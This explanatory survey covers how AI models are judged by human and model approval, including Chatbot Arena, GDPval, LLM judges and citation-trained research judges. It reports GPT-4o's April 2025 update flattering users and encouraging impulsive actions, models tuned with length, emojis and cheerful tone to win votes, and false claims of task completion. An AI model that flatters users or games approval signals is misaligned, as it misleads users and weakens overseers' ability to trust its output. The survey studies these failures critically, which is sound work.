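An assertive tone made crowdworkers miss more errors, but more complex language did not make them miss more factual errors. The researchers compared the crowdworkers' ratings with their own checks, which they acknowledge were not strictly unbiased. Trusting a confident tone is a systematic error, so adding crowdworkers would not correct it. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained annotators with better incentives and measuring how useful an answer is in practice.

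Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). Raters may reward confidence, or good answers may also sound confident. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. The models differed in many other ways, so this is only a hint that RLHF increased assertiveness.

### Limited attention as a formula

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, modifies the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for differences that raters overlook:

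P(A preferred to B) = σ(η + βΔ)

where Δ is how much better A is by the verdict the rater would reach after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β measures how much of that difference raters detect on this particular pair, and is unrelated to the β in the earlier formulas. The term η covers whatever sways them regardless of merit, such as the order of the answers or a confident tone.

If Δ is 2, β is 1 and η is 0, 88% of raters choose A. If the difference is just as large but hard to see, so that β is 0.1, only 55% do. 55% also choose A if raters see everything but the answers are nearly equal, with Δ at 0.2. Xing calls the comparison with low β hard because hidden and the one with small Δ hard because close. A standard reward model treats them alike and rates the two answers about equally. If B also sounds more confident, so that η is −0.5, only 43% choose A in the hidden case.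 Collecting more votes will then make the reward model rate B higher with greater certainty.

A reward model can learn the wrong order even when most raters are right about every pair. Xing proves this with three items, and a version with simpler, invented numbers shows why. A is the best answer, B the second best and C the worst, with a difference of 1 between neighbours. A's advantages are subtle, so β is 0.1 whenever A is involved. C is obviously worse than B, so β is 1 for that pair.

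| Pair | Raters who choose the better answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 52% |
| A and C | 55% |
| B and C | 73% |

If each pair gets the same number of votes, B wins 60% of its comparisons and A wins 54%. A Bradley–Terry model gives B the higher score, although a majority chose A over B in direct comparisons. Training against this reward model would favour B's obvious virtues over A's subtle ones.

Extra votes don't solve the problem, because many combinations of quality, attention and bias fit the same percentages. Even if nothing else sways the raters, the number of votes needed to tell which of two answers is better grows with 1/(β²Δ²), so cutting attention (β) from 1 to 0.1 multiplies it by 100.

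When attention varies between pairs, the votes may not fit any single scale of quality. Xing looked for this inconsistency in human votes between language models on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing them, and found more than chance would produce. This fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, since voters who want different things from different models could produce the same pattern.

Developers could learn more by recording how people reach their verdicts. In a separate set of perceptual comparisons, participants' response times carried information about the size of the difference that single choices did not. The theory also gives a test for scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work they could not judge reliably unaided. Such a method has to increase β on comparisons where the important difference is hidden. Showing raters more informative pairs is no substitute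 if they still can't see how the items in each pair differ.

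## Blind votes as a score and user ratings as a training signal

Chatbot Arena, the website whose votes Xing examined, scores language models directly by its visitors' approval. A visitor types any request, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard for comparing generative AI models.

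The site has no answer key, and visitors ask about whatever they like, so a vote may show which reply a visitor enjoyed more but give only weak evidence of which was correct.

### From votes to ratings

The site scores models with the Bradley–Terry formula described earlier, fitting one number for each model rather than one for each summary. The formula accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, whereas a simple share of wins would be misleading because some models face stronger opponents than others. The site reports the scores on a scale like that of chess ratings. A model should win about 64% of its contests against a model rated 100 points lower, and about 51% against one rated 10 points lower.

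The formula can reliably rank two models that have never been compared directly only if a chain of shared opponents connects them and the published results are a fair sample of how each model performs. It also assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. This can fail if voters notice different things in different pairs.

### Adjusting for style

In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. The group suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted replies, so it added four measures of style to the formula:

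P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The β terms are the two models' strengths. Each z is the difference between the replies in one measure (length, headers, bold text or lists), divided by the total for both replies and then put on a common scale. Before scaling, replies of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, while replies of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02. The regression estimates the strengths together with the γ terms, which show how strongly each measure sways voters.

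Length mattered most. Its coefficient was 0.249, eight times that of lists, the next largest. Several models changed places once the formula accounted for style:

| Model | Rank on all requests | Rank on hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

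The adjustment removes the average advantage of a style whether or not that style makes replies better. A reply that explains its reasoning step by step is longer, but it may also be more accurate. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. Even with those measurements, someone would still have to decide whether voters are wrong to prefer longer replies.

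### A model tuned for votes

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it promoted the model's second-place ranking on the site. But visitors had voted on an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version's replies were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. With style control, it fell from second place to fifth. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

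The organisers published more than 2,000 of the contests. They said in a statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

The drop looks dramatic partly because the scores were so close together, and The Decoder notes that some older models ranked above widely used Claude models. Voters liked the customised version of Maverick much more than the other version, and length and formatting explained only a small part of the difference. Nobody appears to have compared the two versions on questions with known answers, so we can't tell whether the tuning made the model less accurate.

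Tone may explain some of the rest. In a later analysis, Arena had a language model classify the tone of the replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a model to insult them for fun. Those visitors got what they wanted, so their votes are a valid measure of how good the replies were. If a visitor asks about a tax rule, however, a cheerful tone doesn't make the answer more accurate. When the formula included tone and emojis as well as formatting, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose.

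### Testing many variants and publishing one

Singh and colleagues argue that some developers had a further advantage because they could test several variants of a model privately and then publish the score of whichever they chose. The team, which included staff of Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, analysed 2 million contests involving 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025.

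A developer who keeps the best of several scores gains partly from luck. Cohere submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true score on average.

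Arena replied that the margins of error for the two copies overlap, so the difference between their scores could be due to chance. This is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a developer could publish the luckier score.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the simulated gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objects that the simulation assumes an arbitrary spread between variants. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. An 11-point lead raises a model's expected win rate only from 50% to 51.6%, but it can change the ranking when scores are close.

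New votes remove the gain from luck, but a developer can also use private tests to find the variant that voters actually prefer, and that gain lasts however many people vote. Cohere also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, a somewhat larger gap than chance alone would usually produce. Arena says that any sizeable gain has to come from substantial improvements in the model and that helping developers find their best model is good. This follows if approval defines which model is best. But if a variant wins because it sounds more enthusiastic, new votes will confirm its lead without showing that its answers are better.

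Developers can also train on data they collect from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received less than a third. When they trained versions of a model with different amounts of this data, raising its share of the training mixture from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefit on other tasks.

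Arena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items on which a language model, not a person, picks the winner. However, ArenaHard's results correlate closely with the site's own. The narrow gain suggests that the model learned to suit the site's requests and its voters' tastes more than it improved in general.

In its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, and to mark the models it has retired. If a developer tests more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena will label the published score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. These measures address unequal access and luck but don't change voters' tastes.

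### Arena in late 2026

By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes and was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. It sells evaluations to AI developers, and LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among those using them to improve their models, including to better match users' preferences. Votes from the same community can therefore guide a model's development and then determine its rank. Arena also earns money from companies whose models it ranks, which is a conflict of interest even if it never affects the results.

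In October 2026, investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion. According to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), Arena says it has moved beyond human preference to measure factuality and how well models do tasks such as coding. One example from March 2026 is BullshitBench, which asks models questions built on nonsensical premises. The question writers know that these questions have no valid answer, so the test does not depend on whether a reply pleases anyone. Across more than 80 models, the rate of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%.

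Arena has also added an alignment ranking. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that the ranking covers unauthorised actions, facts attributed to the wrong source and false claims to have completed a task. Several OpenAI models lead the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth. Voters can easily miss these faults, so the ranking is most useful if somebody checks each of a model's claims against what it did.

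### Professionals as blind graders

Visitors to Arena can vote within seconds on a subject they know nothing about. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval also uses blind comparisons, but the graders are professionals judging work in their own occupation. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. The 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task would take a professional seven hours.

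For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, other professionals in the same occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human expert. They ranked the pieces and explained their choices. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model completed every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which gave nine comparisons per task for each model.

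The best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders rated as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time. It did particularly well on appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy. These results are from 2025, when OpenAI's models were improving at a roughly steady pace on the benchmark, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do now.

Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained a language model to grade in their place, and it agreed with them 66% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as only 5% below the human figure. But Richie and colleagues' simulations showed that agreement between humans may not be the ceiling, so the automated grader may have more room to improve than that gap implies. OpenAI still recommends human graders.

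### What expert graders can and cannot correct

Expert graders solve several of Arena's problems. They have time to read the files and check a calculation, and they know which mistakes matter in their field, so a model is more likely to lose a comparison because of errors that a casual voter would miss. The task also has a definite purpose, so graders can judge whether a client could use the work.

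The comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who recognised a model's habits could have favoured or penalised it, perhaps without realising.

Presentation also affects the score. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and inspect the layout. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDF files and reduced serious formatting errors in slide decks from 86% of files to 64%. With these changes, graders preferred the model's work 5 percentage points more often. A client would care about black squares too, so some of this gain is a real improvement. But a tidy layout can make a report look more reliable than it is.

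Expert graders are least able to correct errors that their profession shares, such as a standard method of analysis that underestimates some financial risk. GDPval compares finished work but doesn't track what happens when somebody uses it, such as whether an investment plan made money. On questions like these, the graders' approval is better evidence than an Arena vote, but it still has no outside check.

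### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A benchmark that rewards the wrong thing gives a misleading ranking. Training a model on the same kind of human approval can change how it treats its users. OpenAI described such a case in two accounts of an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people then used each week.

OpenAI completed the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. It had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's replies.

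That feedback is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. Each of the changes had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting this tendency.

For example, suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback counts for 20% of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each shifted 20% of the weight to signals like this would pass when tested separately but favour flattery when combined.

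### Why the tests missed it

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it before release. Despite the testers' concerns, managers released the update because users had responded well, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

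The A/B test offered little protection, because its users were new but probably shared the tastes of those whose ratings had shaped the model.

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

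OpenAI then made behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, to test for sycophancy before release, and to let some users try new versions early. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would instead give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

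Long-term satisfaction is still approval, but it is probably better evidence than an immediate rating. Somebody who enjoys being told to quit a job may think differently a month later, after seeing the consequences. But a user who never discovers that the advice was bad will remain satisfied.

Neither account gives figures for the users' ratings or isolates the effect of the new reward, so OpenAI's explanation of the cause remains tentative. Users in the A/B test had approved of the update, but OpenAI judged against it. That verdict was also a human judgment, though it drew on more than the popularity of individual replies. The company could compare the model's behaviour with its published principles, which explicitly discourage sycophancy, and observe how the model behaved with a large number of users.

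### Language models as judges

Human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect (a comparison in GDPval takes about an hour), so many developers have a language model judge replies instead. They usually check this judge against human preferences, as they do with reward models, so it may pass even if it cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this on questions where correctness matters more than style. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions, each with a worked answer. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark whose reference answers came from GPT-4. They found that 15 of these 40 reference answers were wrong or rested on invalid reasoning, and corrected them.

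Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. They marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one test, a judge was given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. It had no reference answer, one it had written itself, or one written by a person.

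The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
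| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | No | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed with the experts much less on questions it could not answer itself. Having the judge write its own reference usually lowered agreement further, because it then compared both candidates with a wrong answer. A human-written reference restored most of the agreement, and the small Qwen model given one judged better overall than GPT-4o did with no reference.

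When marking single answers, the judges also tended to accept wrong answers more often if they had written those answers themselves. The difference was particularly large when they had no reference answer or used one they had written. A developer who uses a model to judge its own answers, or those of a closely related model, may therefore reward mistakes that the judge also makes.

These models are now old, and newer judges can answer many more questions. But developers also use benchmarks to test what the best models can't yet do. For the hardest questions, there may be no model that can judge the answers reliably without help.

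### What a reference answer supplies

A reference can come from a model instead of a person. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference and averaged the results for all five judges. Kappa was 0.69 with human-written answers, 0.61 with human-verified answers from GPT-4o, and 0.46 with no reference. They conclude that a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it, and that checking a model's answer can replace writing one from scratch.

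The experts and the judges both had the human-written references when they marked the answers, so some of their agreement may come from sharing those references. If a reference was wrong, both could have made the same mistake, but that risk is small here because the professionals wrote questions with definite answers and checked each one.

The researchers gave the judges references that people had edited to keep the style but change the answer. Agreement with the experts fell to 0.21, less than half of what it was with no reference. The judges occasionally recognised that a reference was wrong and overruled it, but a plausible, incorrect reference usually made them worse at recognising correct answers. This would be a greater risk on a fuzzy task, where the reference would be an expert's opinion.

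## Research ideas judged by citations, by reviewers and by results

Until someone carries out a research idea, an expert's opinion is often the only evidence of its quality. Once the work is published, other researchers' citations serve as a kind of vote on it. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations to train one model to judge papers and another to propose ideas.

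They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. If c_t(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t after publication, its potential impact is the expected total over all future years:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

A model has good judgment if it usually picks the paper with the higher I from a pair with the same field and date. It is good at proposing ideas if its ideas have a high I on average. Under these definitions, taste is the ability to predict which papers will win a particular form of approval and to propose ideas that win it.

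### Citations as labels

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv by the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, because older papers and papers in busy fields get more citations regardless of quality. They treated the more cited paper in each pair as the better.

To avoid near ties, they kept a pair only if the gap was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the larger count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations is kept, but a pair with 30 and 22 is not, because the gap is only 27%. The current version of the dataset, called SciJudgeBench, has 720,341 training pairs, up from 696,758 in the first version. About 83% are from physics.

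The judge reads both titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning and names the paper it expects to have more citations. It answers eight times for each pair, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not. Training then reinforces each answer according to its advantage over the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

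If six of the eight answers match the label, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each matching answer has an advantage of 0.58, and each of the other two has −1.73. If all eight match, or none does, the model learns nothing from the pair. Tong and colleagues call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from community feedback. It resembles the reward modelling used for summaries, but it gets its comparisons free from the research community instead of paying labellers.

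### How well the judge predicts approval

In testing, the judge saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and got credit only if it was right both times. A judge that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always picked the first paper would score zero. The smallest untrained model scored 5%, so it probably chose by position much of the time. Part of the gain from training may therefore come from more consistent answers, especially in the small models.

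The table shows accuracy before and after training for the two main models, which are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

| Test | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, on papers kept out of training | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| Papers published in 2025 | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |
| Online attention scores | 70.5% → 82.6% | 78.1% → 86.3% |
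| Biology preprints | 53.1% → 56.3% | 65.0% → 70.6% |

The best frontier model on the main test was GPT-5.4 Thinking, with 81.6%. With 1,000 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the larger judge's lead of 1.1 points could be due to chance. Tong and colleagues reported a wider lead in the first version of the paper. Their project page gives 80.6% for the judge and 75.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best frontier model they had tested by then. The untrained models' scores also changed between versions, so the two leads are not strictly comparable, but newer general models seem to have nearly caught up without special training on citations.

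The papers from 2025 are a fairer test, since a model may have read about the success of older papers. Both Qwen3 models came out by early August 2025, and training still raised their accuracy on papers from September to December by about 12 points each, to 80.4% and 81.4%. Training also raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points when both papers in a pair were linked to the same computer scientist or covered very similar topics. The judge can therefore predict which new papers researchers will cite without relying only on famous authors or popular fields.

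The test pairs were fairly easy, however. In the main test, the two papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the larger count. The peer-review test used submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and paired papers from the top tenth of each year's ratings with papers from the bottom tenth. The median gap in ratings was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The judge's 88.5% accuracy shows that it can tell very good submissions from very poor ones, but editors and funders more often have to choose between ideas of similar quality.

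*TastyBench*, an early-stage project posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, had less encouraging results. It asked frontier models to rank papers from summaries and compared the rankings with citation velocity, the rate at which each paper collected citations. The models did badly, and the researchers concluded that they lacked superhuman research taste. A full ranking requires ordering papers with similar citation rates, which may explain some of the difference from Tong and colleagues' results. The researchers also suspected that citations were a flawed measure of taste, in which case the poor results are weak evidence about the models' taste.

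### Training a model to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues then used the smaller judge to train models that propose ideas. The model is given the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It proposes eight ideas for each paper, and the judge compares every pair. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so an idea that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7.

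To test the proposers, the researchers had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on follow-up ideas for 200 other papers. The proposer with 30 billion parameters beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time, and the one with 4 billion beat its own 76.5% of the time. The results were similar for later papers (83.0% and 76.0%). Against the three frontier models' own ideas, the larger proposer won 54.2% of the time on average, up from 30.3% before training.

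Most of this improvement did not depend on the citation data. When the researchers used a judge that had not been trained on citations, the larger proposer still beat its original version 73.0% of the time. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 points. The rest of the improvement came from optimising ideas to suit a language model's existing predictions of what researchers would cite.

The three voting models predicted which idea would have the higher citation count. On pairs of real papers from SciJudgeBench, their majority vote was right 84.4% of the time, which Tong and colleagues take as evidence that the vote is a reasonable measure. But the proposer was trained to win this kind of comparison, using a judge that was given the same text and the same question. The over-optimised Reddit summaries showed that a judge that works on ordinary text can fail on text optimised to score well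 with it. Nobody carried out any of the ideas. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may not fully reflect the ideas' potential, and suggest that future work implement some of them.

### Has the model learned taste?

Tong and colleagues appeal to the philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1757 that the joint verdict of qualified judges can establish a standard of taste. If so, taste is more than personal preference, and a model can learn it from a large enough record of such verdicts. They also cite Kant's idea of taste as a shared sense that takes account of how others would judge.

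Citations have some advantages over the ratings in earlier cases. They pool the views of many specialists, which removes much of the noise in any one person's opinion. They also depend partly on results, because researchers who try a method and see it fail have less reason to build on it. A citation count can therefore contain some evidence from experiments that the original reviewers never saw.

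But Hume's good judges needed practice and freedom from prejudice, while anyone who writes a paper can cite another. People cite work because they rely on it, but also because it is fashionable or they want to criticise it. Hume also gave weight to works that had pleased readers for centuries, whereas Tong and colleagues counted citations for the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the oldest had been out for less than 19 months. They accept that some papers become influential only after a slow start, and a model that recognised such a paper early would lose a point.

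The judge's success on peer-review scores doesn't resolve this, because reviewers and the researchers who cite papers belong to the same community and may share a preference for certain topics or styles. A judge that learned this preference from citations would also do better on peer-review scores. The online attention scores come from Altmetric, which tracks mentions in places such as news and social media. Tong and colleagues say these scores measure attention rather than scientific quality. Training improved the judge almost as much on this test as on peer review, so it may have partly learned what makes a paper popular.

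In an example from the paper, the judge's reasoning is openly about popularity. It compared a paper on an optimisation algorithm with one on generating training instructions, considering their publication dates, topics and "citation momentum". It chose the algorithm paper because methods of that kind stay in use longer. This is a sensible way to predict citations, but it doesn't assess whether the algorithm works.

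The judge also learned from abstracts of finished papers, which usually report the results. A person with taste can recognise a promising idea before anyone has tried it, which is harder than predicting how people will receive a completed study.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. The judge learned to predict which papers researchers cite, and the proposer learned to write abstracts that language models predict researchers will cite. The paper defines taste as the ability to win citations, and by that definition the first result shows that AI can learn part of it. If taste instead means recognising ideas that turn out to be true or useful, citations are only evidence of it. A newer benchmark, *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), has the same limitation, because its labels come from an index of publication data covering six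 disciplines.

### Carrying out the ideas

Trying an idea is a more direct way to find out whether it is good. Si, Hashimoto and Yang had earlier run a study in which experts scored research proposals without seeing any results. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from that study. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24.

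Each researcher chose some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores out of 10 before and after the work.

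| Measure | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Before anyone carried them out, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more and ended up lower on every measure. These final differences are not statistically significant when each idea is one data point. Some become significant when each review is counted separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent, so the first analysis is more reliable. The study therefore does not establish whether the AI ideas were worse.

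Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method beat existing ones, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that the first group had overlooked.

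Some AI ideas also called for work that was hard to carry out. Reviewers were impressed by one that included having native speakers and cultural experts assess the results, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money. A reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made this kind of change to six AI ideas and no human ones. Excluding those six did not alter the conclusions, so the changes explain only a small part of the gap.

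People still assign the final scores, but the effectiveness score depends mainly on whether the method did better than competing methods in the experiments, so it comes close to an outside check. The reviewers who gave the AI ideas an average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness made an error that averaging their scores did not remove.

Si and colleagues also checked whether the ideas that scored well as proposals scored well as projects. The correlation between overall scores was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For AI ideas, the correlation between excitement scores was −0.32. With so few ideas, each figure has a standard error of more than 0.2, so a moderate positive relationship remains possible. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks that use researchers' preferences between proposals as labels, as Baig and colleagues do for AI safety.

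The study covers a narrow kind of research and a model from 2024, and newer models may propose ideas that work more often. The reward for Tong and colleagues' proposer came entirely from a judge that read abstracts, so its training favored appealing abstracts more strongly than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did. The proposer's ideas could therefore lose more of their appeal when tested.

### Predicting which of two ideas will win

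Carrying out every idea is expensive, so researchers would like to predict the results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a model to do this. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules, and removed the results from the descriptions. They counted the idea that won on more of the paper's benchmarks as the better one, requiring at least three benchmarks and dropping ties.

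They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one idea published after June 2024, the model's knowledge cutoff. The system could also search for earlier papers. Human annotators checked the test pairs against the original papers in four rounds, and the share of labels they found wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%.

Training raised accuracy from about 52% to 77%. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but their test, like Tong and colleagues', presented the ideas in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Random guessing would score 25% on such a test, so some of the improvement may again come from more consistent answers. When GPT-4.1 was instead trained only on its own written reasoning that had led to correct predictions, it scored 48%. An older model, GPT-3.5, rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%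 when trained on the results, which suggests that no simple trick solves the task and that it requires knowledge of recent research.

Wen and colleagues then compared the system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs from natural language processing. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). If we treat the two scores as independent, the gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it is suggestive but could be due to chance. Choosing the most accurate researcher on each topic after the fact gave 60.0%.

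The researchers were often misled by mathematically complex ideas that worked badly, while the system was not. A model trained on the researchers' votes would have learned to favour complexity too. Because the labels recorded how well the ideas worked, the system could gain points by disagreeing with the researchers.

The system may itself have used shortcuts. Authors usually publish methods that beat the alternatives, so a model could do well by identifying which idea is the paper's own proposal. Wen and colleagues tested for several such shortcuts. Accuracy did not depend much on whether the newer idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the system. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other features the system might favour. Across the 289 they tested, accuracy averaged 81.3% where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5%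 where it did not. The system therefore had some biases but was often right despite them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out others.

Unpublished ideas avoid some of these problems. Wen and colleagues used ideas that hired researchers had carried out, and compared each with the existing method it was meant to improve on. The system correctly picked the better one in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least this well about 8% of the time. Always choosing the existing method would also score well if most of the new ideas failed.

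### When experts agree and are still wrong

A researcher in the comparison with Wen and colleagues' system agreed with the majority of the five 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would each agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. The researchers may therefore have had few shared views about most of the pairs, and their low accuracy could reflect a lack of useful information as much as shared mistakes.

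*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) provides a clearer case of shared error. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B tests predicted the outcomes of 50 past tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. They were no more accurate when they felt confident. Yet they agreed strongly with each other, with an average kappa of 0.53.

When n people's judgments have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging them removes only as much noise as averaging this many independent judgments:

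n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.54 between their opinions, the 15 practitioners were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones (15/8.56). Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests, so pooling their opinions did not help. The study attributes the agreement to folk wisdom shared across the profession.

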